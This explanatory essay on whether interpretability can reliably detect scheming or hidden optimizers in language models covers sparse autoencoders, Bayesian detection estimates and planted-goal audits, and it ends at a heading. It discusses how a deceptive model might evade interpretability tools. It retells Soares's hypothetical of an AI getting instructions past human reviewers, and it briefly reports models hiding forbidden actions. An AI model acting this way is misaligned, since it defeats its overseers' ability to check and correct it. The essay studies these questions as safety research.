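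In a 2025 forum post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda asked how much of a model people would need to understand, and offered 90%, 99% and 99.99% as possible answers. For the optimizer whose ten parts are all needed, these levels of coverage give detection probabilities of about 0.35, 0.90 and 0.999. One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with anything hidden in it. People who replied accepted some of this in principle but doubted that it was feasible. One estimated that the best existing explanations covered 20 to 50% of the small parts of models that they addressed. Another warned that a supposedly understood part could still carry unexplained information, for example in the exact values of its activations.

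Since coverage is a poor guide, researchers have to measure *d* directly, on models known to contain something to find. Auditors began doing this in 2025 by planting goals in models. Comparing methods is still difficult. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey from November 2026, finds that different interpretability methods use incompatible metrics, and counts evaluation among the field's most pressing open problems. It recommends interpretability as one layer of defence among several. How much another layer adds depends on whether it misses the same things as the others. If a model has a 0.2 probability of containing an optimizer, and two independent methods that would each detect an optimizer half the time both find nothing, the probability falls to 0.059. If the two methods always fail on the same models, it falls only to 0.111, the same as with one method alone.

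## How optimists and pessimists read the gap in coverage, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, nobody knew how likely a search of a language model was to find a hidden optimizer. Researchers could explain only a few circuits and a minority of neurons, so anyone judging the danger had to make assumptions about the rest. Some optimists expected better tools to explain the rest, while others thought a dangerous optimizer was so improbable that the gap hardly mattered. Pessimists expected the unexplained part to contain whatever was most important for judging the danger.

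### Getting rid of superposition

In "Phase Changes as Cause For Hope", a passage in the toy-model paper, Elhage and colleagues considered the worry that engineers might keep reducing superposition without ever eliminating it. The abrupt borders in their toy networks suggested that it could be eliminated. One side of such a border has no superposition at all, so an auditor could list the features of a model that crossed to that side.

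Superposition is easy to remove from a toy model. Penalizing the total size of the hidden activations is enough, because training then drops the features that matter least. The researchers expected this to hurt a language model's performance badly, since so many of its features are rare. For example, language models had information about several of the paper's own authors, who presumably appear in far fewer than one in a million tokens. A model without superposition might have to lose such information or be much larger.

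Elhage and colleagues saw ways to reduce superposition with less extra computation or loss of performance. In a mixture-of-experts model, the neurons form blocks and only a few blocks run on any input, so neurons for German can stay idle while the model processes French. If a tenth of the neurons run at a time, the model can have ten times as many neurons for the same computation, and features have less need to share them. In an ordinary model, a small reduction in superposition might also barely raise the loss, because training should settle on an amount of superposition where small changes hardly affect the loss. If the loss rises with the square of the distance from that point, removing a tenth of the superposition raises the loss a hundredth as much as removing all of it.

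They thought even a poor model without superposition would help researchers, who could use its features as a known answer when studying ordinary models. It would help an auditor less, because the penalty removes unimportant features first, and a search that runs only on rare inputs would probably consist of such features. An auditor who found no optimizer in the stripped-down model would have learned little about the model people use.

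Eight months later, in *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) returned to the hope of listing every feature to support claims such as "a model will never manipulate us". Machine learning normally measures average performance on a known kind of data, which can't show that a model will never do something. Olah called his idea vague and highly speculative, and said it had a significant chance of not working.

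A complete list might run to many millions of features, but Olah saw signs that it would be organised, like a large database. Anthropic's SoLU models seemed to have neurons for "token X in language Y". With 1,000 words and 20 languages, such a family has 20,000 members, but an auditor could describe it in a sentence. Features outside such families would still need individual attention, and a hidden optimizer might be one of them. If there were too many features for people to examine, AI systems might examine them instead. Olah was wary of this, partly because interpretability would then tend to fail in the same cases as other approaches to safety.

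Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who taught interpretability to newcomers to AI safety, thought the plan could never work. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), he argued that no feature is dangerous by itself. A feature that responds to guns may belong to a system that only recognises guns. He worried about abilities of the whole model, such as hacking or situational awareness (a model's knowledge of its own circumstances). Situational awareness probably consists of ordinary knowledge, such as the date and what the user needs, and a model without that knowledge would be less useful.

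Elhage and colleagues had already accepted that a list of features is not enough, and had based the safety claim on circuits instead. Segerie saw this as the same plan reworded, and said circuits were proving hard to explain. His example was a model with only two layers. After researchers had refined their account of one copying mechanism four times, the account recovered 86% of the loss, a measure of how much of the model's performance it explains.

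Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on Segerie's post that this was the wrong way to reason about new science, because breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it does not make any search that people could run in 2023 more likely to find a hidden optimizer if one exists.

### Low priors that needed no search

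Other optimists placed their confidence in the models. They wrote mainly about scheming, the deceptive case from the 2019 paper, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims during training so that it can pursue its own later. David Wheaton, in *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, put the probability of scheming below 1% for AI powerful enough to transform society. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, suggested a probability of 0.1% or less that scheming would emerge spontaneously in future systems. Neither figure is a prior for hidden optimizers in general, because a model could run a search without deceiving anyone.

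Belrose and Pope were answering the counting argument, which AI safety researcher Joe Carlsmith had set out in a report. The argument is that a model with almost any long-term goal could decide to scheme and would then earn high reward in training, whereas a model that doesn't scheme needs one of a few specific goals to earn high reward. Models that scheme would therefore outnumber those that don't, and training would probably produce one. Belrose and Pope replied that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn to add.

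There are 100 million ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 9,999, and 19,999 possible sums. Suppose a network trains on 992 of these addition problems. A function that gets all 992 right can give any answer to the other 99,999,008, and for each of them only one of the 19,999 possible answers is correct. Almost all such functions fail on almost every new problem, yet real networks trained on 992 problems do generalise to new ones. Networks can represent the functions that fail. When Tom Goldstein and colleagues rewarded failure on held-out data, they got networks that were nearly perfect on the training set and no better than chance elsewhere. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks and ended at one that scored 98.5% on new data.

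Hubinger and others replied that Belrose and Pope should have counted settings of the weights. Many more settings produce a simple function than a complicated one, so someone who counts settings should expect networks to learn addition. The same count might still favour schemers, because a model with any goal can perform well in training by giving the right answers in order to pass, and there are far more unwanted goals than helpful ones.

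One reader responded with an experiment by Langosco and colleagues, in which a video game agent had learned to run to the right instead of fetching a coin because the coin had always been at the right-hand edge. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training episodes corrected this. But the agent was far too simple to scheme, so the experiment shows how easily training can fix a mistaken goal that an agent isn't hiding. It doesn't show what training does to a model that conceals such a goal. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, continued the argument.

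Alex Turner had published two papers built on counting arguments, which he now called irrelevant. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he made a narrower claim than Belrose and Pope. He thought it implausible that developers would produce a schemer just by scaling up networks, training them on text and adding light reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer. One commenter on the post put the probability nearer 5% than 0.1%. Another, who accepted Turner's main point, agreed with that figure and added that the risk grows as developers use more and stronger reinforcement learning. A later critic pointed out that developers had already gone further by applying reinforcement learning to models' written reasoning. Turner's claim about light training therefore doesn't automatically apply to those models.

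Neither Turner nor Belrose and Pope based their arguments on a failed search inside a language model. Belrose and Pope cited no circuit or feature, only general claims about networks. One was that deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would make the long chains of if-then reasoning in scheming hard to implement. Turner argued that the arguments for scheming are bad, and that people who stop expecting schemers no longer need worst-case interpretability. The fact that part of a model remains uninterpreted is therefore no objection to these writers, though evidence that training favours schemers would be.

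### Why pessimists began with a high prior

Hubinger argued in his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (August 2022) that deception is the default outcome of machine learning. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reasoned from the only known case of an optimization process producing a general intelligence. Natural selection optimized humans to pass on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. Yudkowsky expected gradient descent to go wrong in a similar way.

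Belrose and Pope read the same case differently. They thought evolution has the easier task of producing creatures that behave the right way only in situations they are likely to meet, and that gradient descent has the same task. A reader answered with South Korea's fertility rate of 0.78 children per woman. This one example is striking evidence that a selected creature can depart from what selection favoured, but it doesn't show how often trained networks will.

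Yudkowsky had little hope that interpretability would help. He wrote that pictures of a transformer's attention do not answer the question "So was it planning how to kill us or not?" He also expected GPT-3's thoughts to be alien even to someone who could decode its numbers. He argued that if researchers caught a model of middling ability planning to kill people, they still wouldn't know how to build a more powerful model that wasn't planning to.

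A critic in a later forum discussion objected to the claim that people have no idea what happens inside networks, correctly pointing out that researchers had published partial analyses of several. But the best-understood network in 2021 was an image classifier, and no analysis of a large language model came close to answering Yudkowsky's question about plans.

### Would a dangerous optimizer be conspicuous?

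Some accounts of scheming describe a model with a "goal slot" and a separate engine that pursues whatever goal it holds. Belrose and Pope thought training was unlikely to produce this design, because a general engine has to keep information that is useless for its current goal and can't take shortcuts that suit one task. They preferred to think of a model as a bundle of habits that people may or may not choose to describe as pursuing a goal.

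If training rarely builds a separate goal into a network, one route to scheming is less likely, but searches for hidden optimizers are also less informative. A separate goal would be one of the easiest signs of an optimizer to recognise. An auditor who finds none would therefore learn little about optimizers of other kinds.

Belrose and Pope also argued that an optimizer could be present and harmless. They imagined a hospital system that uses a language model to generate *N* surgical plans, has a classifier estimate the chance that each will lead to a malpractice suit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. This system fits the 2019 definition of an optimizer. Raising *N* makes it more likely to find plans that fool the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, but does not make it plot against the hospital's lawyers. An auditor who found such a search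 would still need to know what it was capable of.

Nate Soares, a pessimist and colleague of Yudkowsky, argued in 2023 that deception doesn't require a separate component. He imagined an AI that sends experiments to a laboratory and has been trained to abandon any thought about deceiving its developers. The AI notices that long instructions cause delays. The delays happen because people are checking the instructions, but the AI can't think about the checking directly. So it translates the problem into an abstract graph, a general technique that has worked before. A standard solver then finds that the AI should send a dozen smaller requests first and submit the long one on a particular weekday. Each step is useful in ordinary work and none looks deceptive, but together they get the instructions past the reviewers.

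Soares admitted that the details of his story were implausible. The story is a good reason to doubt a search for a "deception" feature, and Segerie used it that way. It is a weaker reason to doubt a search for optimizers, because the AI in the story has a general-purpose solver, which an auditor might recognise even when it was working on a harmless task. Neel Nanda guessed in 2025 that important capabilities, including deception, are in the clean and readable part of a model, though he wasn't sure.

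Segerie also quoted a warning from Hubinger that a deceptive model need not be thinking about deception when the auditor looks. Just as a factory cleaning robot has no plan for a jungle, a model that has never had a chance to seize power may have no plan for doing so, but could still make one when the chance came. In that case, an auditor who looked earlier would find no plan because the model had not yet made one.

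Segerie hoped that dangerous plans would be easy to see elsewhere. He thought the first AI systems of roughly human ability would have to write out much of their reasoning in English, where people could monitor it. Fabien Roger, who had proposed this, gave it a 20% chance of being true, while Segerie put it closer to 60%. Segerie expected that if developers discovered deception in a GPT model, they would do so by prompting it, with interpretability playing at most a supporting role.

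### Would it resist being read?

Hubinger's *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* sorts the tools that researchers would need into eight levels. The levels depend on how much of the model a tool covers, whether it still works if developers train against it, and whether the model is trying to evade it.

| What the tool can do | For parts of a model | For a whole model that is not deceptive | For a whole model, even if deceptive |
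|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the finished model | Level 1 | Level 4 | Level 7 |
| Explain how training produced it | Level 2 | Level 5 | Level 7 |
| Keep working when developers train against it | Level 3 | Level 6 | Level 8 |

At level 4, researchers could reliably tell whether a model contains a particular kind of algorithm, such as optimization, provided the model isn't trying to hide it. Hubinger pointed out that people with only level 4 tools can't tell whether a model is deceptive, so they can't tell whether level 4 is enough. Segerie judged in 2023 that the field had reached level 2.

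A tool at level 6 has to withstand gradient descent, which will exploit any flaw in the tool if developers reward a model for looking clean. Yudkowsky had similarly argued that training against a detector of bad thoughts produces some better thoughts and some bad thoughts that are harder to detect. Hubinger expected a deceptive model to be even harder to withstand. Gradient descent takes small, simple steps that researchers might learn to follow, while a clever model could adopt a policy such as acting aligned until something very strange happens. It wouldn't need to know how its own weights encode its thoughts, just as a person might learn to fool a lie detector without knowing much neuroscience. He acknowledged that gradient descent might instead be the harder of the two to withstand, because it has direct access to the weights and uses far more computation.

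In one forum exchange, a participant thought that even a sophisticated deceiver might be easy to catch by reading its internals, because a person whose mind advanced aliens could read would not know how to hide a deceptive thought. Another replied that the better comparison was a person whose mind five-year-olds could read. Which comparison fits depends on how sophisticated the tools are relative to the model. Neither side could cite an example in these years, because nobody had found a language model that tried to evade an interpretability tool.

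To get around this problem, Hubinger proposed looking for something that deception requires and that a model has less reason to hide. For instance, a model that plans only a few seconds ahead probably can't scheme, so developers might check how far ahead a model plans. This "precursor checking" works only if the precursor is necessary for deception. Hubinger noted that a model with a short planning horizon might still cooperate with later versions of itself and so behave like one with a long horizon.

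Peter Park objected more broadly in 2022 that what an AI does depends on its interaction with the world, so predicting its behaviour may require simulating far more than the network. One reply was that people may not need a full prediction, since coarse facts about a model, such as whether it is trying to deceive them, could be much easier to extract. *Against blanket arguments against interpretability* responded similarly to cryptographic proofs that undetectable behaviour is possible, arguing that gradient descent finds only algorithms it can learn, which are unlikely to be as scrambled as a cipher. The proofs do rule out a guarantee of detection for every possible network, but the probability of detection in ordinary trained networks still has to be measured.

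### Who has to prove what

Belrose and Pope put the burden of proof on people who predict scheming. They thought talk of hidden inner goals led only to "unfalsifiable speculation". *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* later made a similar complaint, that Yudkowsky and Soares offered no theory that data could refute. A reader of Belrose and Pope's essay replied that claims about inner goals are unfalsifiable only if nobody ever builds interpretability tools good enough to check them. This seems right. The hypothesis was largely untested with the tools of 2024, but that does not mean it was impossible to test.

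Yudkowsky put the burden of proof on developers, not their critics. He complained that AI companies spent less effort looking for flaws in their plans than engineers spend double-checking an ordinary bridge. Turner worried that some of the laws activists and researchers were seeking in Washington rested on unsound arguments. He was willing to support rules that would take effect if people observed a model seeking power on its own, but not laws that treated this as probable.

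The two sides disagreed partly about which error is worse, and evidence about networks can't settle that. Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 1 if it is safe and a harm of 1,000 if it is a schemer. Release is worthwhile on average only if the probability of a schemer is below 1 in 1,001. Belrose and Pope's upper figure of 0.1% is almost exactly at that limit, and the 5% that commenters on Turner's post suggested is about fifty times the limit. If the harm is only 10, the limit rises to about 9%, and both figures fall below it. People can therefore agree on the probability and still disagree about whether developers must first prove the model safe.

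### What a weak search could settle

Suppose that three people apply their priors to the same model. An optimist starts at 0.001, in line with Belrose and Pope, and a moderate starts at 0.05, the figure from the discussion of Turner's post. A pessimist who regards scheming as the default might start at 0.9, though neither Hubinger nor Yudkowsky gave that number. An auditor then searches the model and finds nothing. By Bayes' rule, their probabilities become:

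| Prior | If the search had a 2% chance of success | 90% chance | 99.9% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.00098 | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| 0.05 | 0.049 | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9 | 0.898 | 0.47 | 0.009 |

After the weakest search, all three are right to believe almost exactly what they believed before, because even the pessimist expected it to find nothing. The pessimist gave that result a 98.2% chance, and the optimist gave it 99.998%. If the search had a 90% chance of detecting a hidden optimizer that was present, the pessimist would have expected it to find one 81% of the time and would have been surprised when it found nothing.

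A weak search can still be worth running because a positive result can be strong evidence. Suppose the search with a 2% chance of success raises a false alarm in only one clean model in 10,000. If it flags a model as a schemer, the optimist's probability rises from 0.001 to about 0.17, and the moderate's from 0.05 to about 0.91.

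## Attempts to list every feature, 2023 to 2026

A full list of a model's features would make any search of the model much stronger. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues named three ways to get one. Developers could build models without superposition. They could leave a model unchanged and then work out which directions in its activations represent features. Or they could combine the two approaches, changing a model just enough to make its features easier to find.

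The second route seemed to require a huge amount of computation. Nobody knew how many features a layer held, and Elhage and colleagues thought a very large model might have at least a thousand times as many features as neurons. The first route seemed cleaner, and Anthropic spent a good deal of time on it before giving it up.

### Why removing superposition was not enough

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) reported in *Towards Monosemanticity* that they had trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to unrelated things.

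Training can favour a neuron that responds to two features over one that responds to a single feature. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and each input contains exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, each of which determines a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly when A is present and otherwise divides its probability evenly among three words, for a loss of ln 3. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always divides its probability evenly between two words, and the average loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

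A penalty on squared errors doesn't always create this incentive, which helps explain why some toy networks were monosemantic. But language models don't use this penalty in training, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to a model's design could not make it fully monosemantic. That also ruled out using a fully monosemantic model to check interpretations of ordinary ones.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

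The second route became the main one, and its usual tool was the sparse autoencoder. This is a second, simpler network that reads the activations of the first and rewrites them as a sum of a few features from a long list. Its encoder works out how active each feature is:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here x is the layer's activation, eᵢ is a list of weights and cᵢ is a constant. The decoder then rebuilds the activation from the features' directions dᵢ, each of length 1, and a constant b:

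x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Gradient descent adjusts all of these numbers over a very large sample of activations to minimise the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term penalizes errors in reproducing the activation. The second, weighted by λ, penalizes feature activity. This favours explanations that use few features.

The triangle from the toy model shows why the second term matters. Its three directions add up to zero. If only the first feature is present, with a value of 0.8, the activities (0.8, 0, 0) reproduce the activation exactly. So do (1.8, 1, 1), because the extra 1 on every feature cancels out. The second term is 0.8λ for the first set of activities and 3.8λ for the second, so training pushes toward the first, which is the correct one.

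The same term also introduces errors. In this example, the total loss is lowest when the autoencoder's value for the feature is 0.8 − λ/2 instead of 0.8. With λ = 0.1, that value is 0.75, and a feature weaker than 0.05 would be set to zero. Limiting the length of the list also favours common features. If two features are equally strong, but one appears in 1 token in 1,000 and the other in 1 in 10 million, learning the common one reduces the average error 10,000 times as much.

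An auditor who uses the finished list may miss features that are only in the remainder, x − x̂. The labels may also be wrong, because people or language models usually write them after looking at the text that activates each feature most strongly.

### From toy data to a layer of 512 neurons

In December 2022, Lee Sharkey and colleagues at the company Conjecture tested the method on artificial activations whose features they knew. *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* describes activations built from twice as many features as dimensions. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to appear together. The autoencoder recovered almost exactly the directions the researchers had used, which slightly surprised them. It did so over a nearly tenfold range of λ, and with lists up to eight times as long as the true list of features.

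They also found that when λ was too low, the autoencoder reproduced the activations well but learned the wrong features. A small remainder therefore doesn't prove that the list is correct. The true directions in real activations are unknown, so Sharkey and colleagues proposed indirect checks, such as whether lists of different lengths agree. When they applied these checks to a small six-layer language model, the results looked so different from the toy results that they called for more experiments before drawing conclusions.

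Ten months later, Bricken and colleagues got much clearer results from a simpler model. They trained autoencoders on 8 billion activations from a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons, producing lists of 512 to 131,072 features. They studied a list of 4,096 most closely.

One feature on that list responds to Arabic script. Only 0.13% of the training tokens are Arabic, but they make up 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. When the researchers forced the feature to stay on, the model's output changed accordingly, and a second model trained from different random weights had a very similar feature. No neuron responds to Arabic in the same way. The researchers checked the 20 passages that most strongly activated each neuron and found Arabic in only one passage, for one neuron. The list therefore improved coverage by including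 a feature that an auditor who read the neurons would have had no reason to suspect existed.

It was harder to say when such a list is complete. The list of 512 features had one for base64-encoded data, and the list of 4,096 had three. One of the three fired more on letters and another more on digits. The researchers saw no pattern in the third until they noticed that it fired on base64 that decodes to readable text. A list of 16,384 had many more. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that similar features form tight clusters and that a short list summarises a longer one. If so, an auditor can start with the short list, but the distinction that matters may appear only in a longer one.

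Bricken and colleagues wrote that the question they were least able to answer was how much of the layer they had explained. For a partial answer, they replaced the layer's real activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and ran the model. With 4,096 features, this raised the loss 21% as much as removing the layer's output did, so the features recovered 79% of the layer's contribution to reducing the loss. With 131,072 features and a low sparsity penalty, they recovered 94.5%.

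Bricken and colleagues warned against reading too much into these numbers. They expected a long tail of features, so each further percentage point would need more features than the one before. The calculation also counts everything in the reconstruction, whether or not anyone can explain it. A stricter test would replace each feature's activity with what its written explanation predicts. They estimated that a simple version of this test, for 100,000 features and one passage of 4,096 tokens, would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 at 2023 prices.

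### The missing London boroughs

In May 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a model in public use. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes three lists of features, all learned from the residual stream at the middle of the model. Many of the features were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the list | Share dead | Features left | Rough frequency at which a concept had an even chance of its own feature |
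|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2% | 1 million | 1 in 1 million tokens |
| 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1 in 2.7 million tokens |
| 34 million | 65% | 12 million | 1 in 12 million tokens |

On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

The researchers checked for missing features by looking for ones that matched facts the model could recall. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all 32 London boroughs, and tens of streets in many of them. In the longest list, the researchers found features for only about 60% of the boroughs and found no feature for the other 13 or so. This is unusually direct evidence that the list was incomplete, but the researchers could get it only because they knew what to look for. They had no similar way to notice a missing feature for a goal that nobody suspected.

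Chemical elements that people often write about nearly always had a feature, and obscure ones did not. Cities, animals and foods followed much the same pattern. If that pattern holds, a concept that appears once in a billion tokens needs a list with about a billion live features. The computation needed to train an autoencoder grows with the length of the list multiplied by the amount of training data, and the amount of data needed probably grows with the length too. Going from 12 million live features to a billion would then take roughly 7,000 times as much computation. Anthropic described the result as a "rough conceptual map" and acknowledged that finding every feature in this way would take far more computation than training the model had.

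A hidden optimizer whose search runs only on rare inputs is the easiest kind to pack into superposition, and its features are the ones such a list is most likely to leave out. A concept can still be detectable without a feature of its own. The researchers point out that features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City, so an unlisted goal might still show up as an odd combination of listed features, though an auditor would have to recognise it.

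The lists also covered only one point in the model. A search needs several steps in sequence, so an auditor with a list of the middle layer's features sees only what the earlier steps have left in the residual stream.

Labels were also a problem, because a label based on a feature's strongest activations can hide its other uses, as it can with neurons. The best-known feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds most strongly to the Golden Gate Bridge, but *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that most of the text that activates it has nothing to do with the bridge. The Arabic feature in the smaller model has the same problem to a lesser degree, since only 25% of the tokens that barely activated it were Arabic. Such labels are still a reasonable guide to what a feature mostly does, because strong activations affect the output more.

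### What the remainder is worth

A reconstruction that recovers most of the loss can still leave out much of what a model has learned. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single point in a language model made the model predict about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computation. Studying circuits means inserting autoencoders at several layers at once, which may make the predictions even worse.

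The usual score makes this hard to see because it compares the autoencoder with deleting a layer's activations entirely, which does extreme damage. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, and deleting its activations at one layer raises the loss to 12.0. An autoencoder that raises it to 2.2 recovers 98% of the difference. But if lowering the loss from 2.2 to 2.0 takes ten times as much training computation, the model with the autoencoder performs only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation.

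Leo Gao, who had trained large autoencoders at OpenAI, largely agreed and said that the usual score is misleadingly high. Nanda thought the point was probably right but noted that converting a loss into an amount of computation is hard, so Bushnaq's figures are rough. They still suggest that the remainder contains much of what separates a strong model from a weak one. An autoencoder could therefore score 98% on the usual measure and miss most of a model's rarer abilities, which might include planning.

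### Explanations that also fit random networks

Another common way to judge a list is by how many of its features people can explain. Because there can be millions of features, researchers have language models write and grade the explanations. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether good grades show that an autoencoder has found something the network learned.

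Researchers trained autoencoders on Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on untrained versions of the same models with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder. For each feature, a language model wrote an explanation, then read passages with certain words marked and used the explanation to judge whether the feature had fired on those words.

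In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, and in the largest model the results overlapped. A control in which every token received a fresh random vector each time scored close to chance, so the method can give low scores when there is nothing to find. Heap and colleagues suspect that random networks do well because language is already sparse. A word such as "serendipitous" is rare, and a random network may pass the word's vector along in a form that an autoencoder can detect.

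Bricken and colleagues had made a similar check by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model, and they found a clear difference between the original and shuffled versions. Most of the interpretable features in the shuffled model responded to single tokens. Heap and colleagues also found a clear difference between trained and random networks in the smallest models, but it narrowed as the models grew. Even in large models, features in later layers of trained networks responded to a wider variety of tokens, while those in random networks still responded to only one or a few.

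The result shows that the share of features with a good explanation is not a measure of coverage, though it doesn't show that the features of trained models are illusory. A list could score well with thousands of features that track single words and still omit the learned computation, which would include any optimizer.

### When simpler tools did better

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The hard cases used kinds of jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) that the detectors had not been trained on. The researchers had hoped that a detector built from a few readable features would rely less on accidental patterns than a linear probe, which can use any direction in the activations. But the linear probe did better, with nearly perfect results and little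 compute. The team decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) also found that simpler methods gave similar results to autoencoders on tasks where autoencoders had at first looked promising, such as spotting poor-quality datasets. They did not rule out that autoencoders might be useful for other tasks.

These comparisons are a little unfair to autoencoders as auditing tools. A probe needs examples of what it should detect, and nobody has a set of examples of a hidden optimizer in a language model. A list of features, by contrast, might contain something no one thought to look for. Even so, the DeepMind result casts doubt on how much the list covers. The probe's success shows that the activations contained information about harmful intent, so some of it must have been missing from the list or spread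 over too many features for the detector to use.

*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* also reports that features that seem interpretable often fail to activate when they should. Bricken and colleagues had seen this with the Arabic feature, which did not activate on the common prefix "al-" because a second Arabic feature activated there instead. A model may therefore be planning even when a feature labelled "planning" is inactive.

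### One prompt at a time

By 2025, researchers at Anthropic were using features to trace a model's computations. In circuit tracing, they replace parts of the model with a more readable substitute built from learned features, then graph how those features influence one another on a single prompt. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model. In one example, the model showed a modest kind of planning by representing possible rhyme words before it started writing the line that would end with one of them.

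Tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Suppose an auditor has a prompt that would set off any hidden search, and that tracing works on such prompts as often as on others. The probability of detecting a search that exists is then 0.25, and finding nothing lowers the probability of an optimizer from 0.2 to about 0.16. Trying more prompts would add little if the same obstacle, such as features missing from the substitute model, made the search untraceable every time.

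Explaining a quarter of prompts is also very different from explaining a quarter of a model. In October 2026, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. His figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and nobody has agreed on the units. Hilton was responding to *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, in which Cammarata argues that neurons themselves are readable, so researchers don't need a second network to list features. If Hilton is right, even an optimizer with ten scattered parts, any one of which would give it away, has only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of having a part in the explained portion. If 30% of the model were explained, the chance would be 97%.

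### Changed aims

In 2025 some people still hoped that interpretability would make AI systems safe. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in an essay that year that it was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards for powerful AI. The idea is attractive because a deceptive model can write whatever people want to read, but faking its internal computation seems much harder.

Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, had once believed that interpretability could reliably detect deception, but no longer did. In May 2025 he asked how much of a model people would need to understand to rule out a deception circuit, and argued that nobody knew how to prove one was absent. Researchers have no ground truth to check their findings against, so they can't be sure how much they have missed. He was more hopeful about using interpretability to show that a model was misaligned,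 but thought that failing to show it would be little evidence that the model was safe. He still wanted interpretability as one imperfect safeguard among several, and suggested using probes that need little compute as a first check, which could trigger checks that need more.

On December 1, 2025, Nanda, Lewis Smith and their colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from ambitious reverse engineering over the previous year. They planned to choose problems that bear directly on making advanced AI go well, prefer those where their skills gave them an advantage, and measure their progress by experiment. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda's first example was Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised that it was being tested. Researchers can make progress on such questions without listing everything else the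 model represents.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team had historically aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable parts, but had shifted its priorities substantially towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

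Part of the reason was that models had become harder to monitor by reading their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its steps, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This weakens Segerie's 2023 hope that dangerous plans would appear in plain English. Models had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out what they had been "thinking" at the time.

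Neither team had shown that a complete list is impossible, but both had turned to work that can raise the chance of detecting a particular kind of misbehaviour while doing little to make the list more complete. That work makes sense for an investigator who already knows which model misbehaved and on which input. It is much less useful for showing that a model contains no optimizer, because that claim also covers inputs nobody has tried.

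Sparse autoencoders remained in use. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) called them a valuable tool in *Circuits Updates* that June, and auditors had by then used them to look for planted goals. Newer tools don't try to list every feature. The Jacobian lens estimates how activity in a middle layer tends to affect the model's output, and uses that estimate to identify concepts the model is representing but may not have written down. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved the lens by sorting activations into clusters, fitting a separate estimate to each cluster and mostly discarding the clusters that gave poor readings. In their tests, the new version more reliably revealed the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. The researchers could specify those steps in advance, so the tests don't show how often the lens would miss an unexpected step.

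## Audits of models with planted goals, 2025 to 2026

Researchers can also use the auditing game that Olah's team played with image classifiers in 2019 to estimate a search's detection probability. One group trains a model to have a secret goal or habit, another group investigates it, and the estimate is the share of investigations that succeed. Researchers began doing this with language models in 2025.

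The success rate of audits done with a tool means little on its own. Researchers also need to run the audit without the tool, to see whether it helps, and to include models with no planted goal, to measure how often auditors raise a false alarm.

### Four teams and one model

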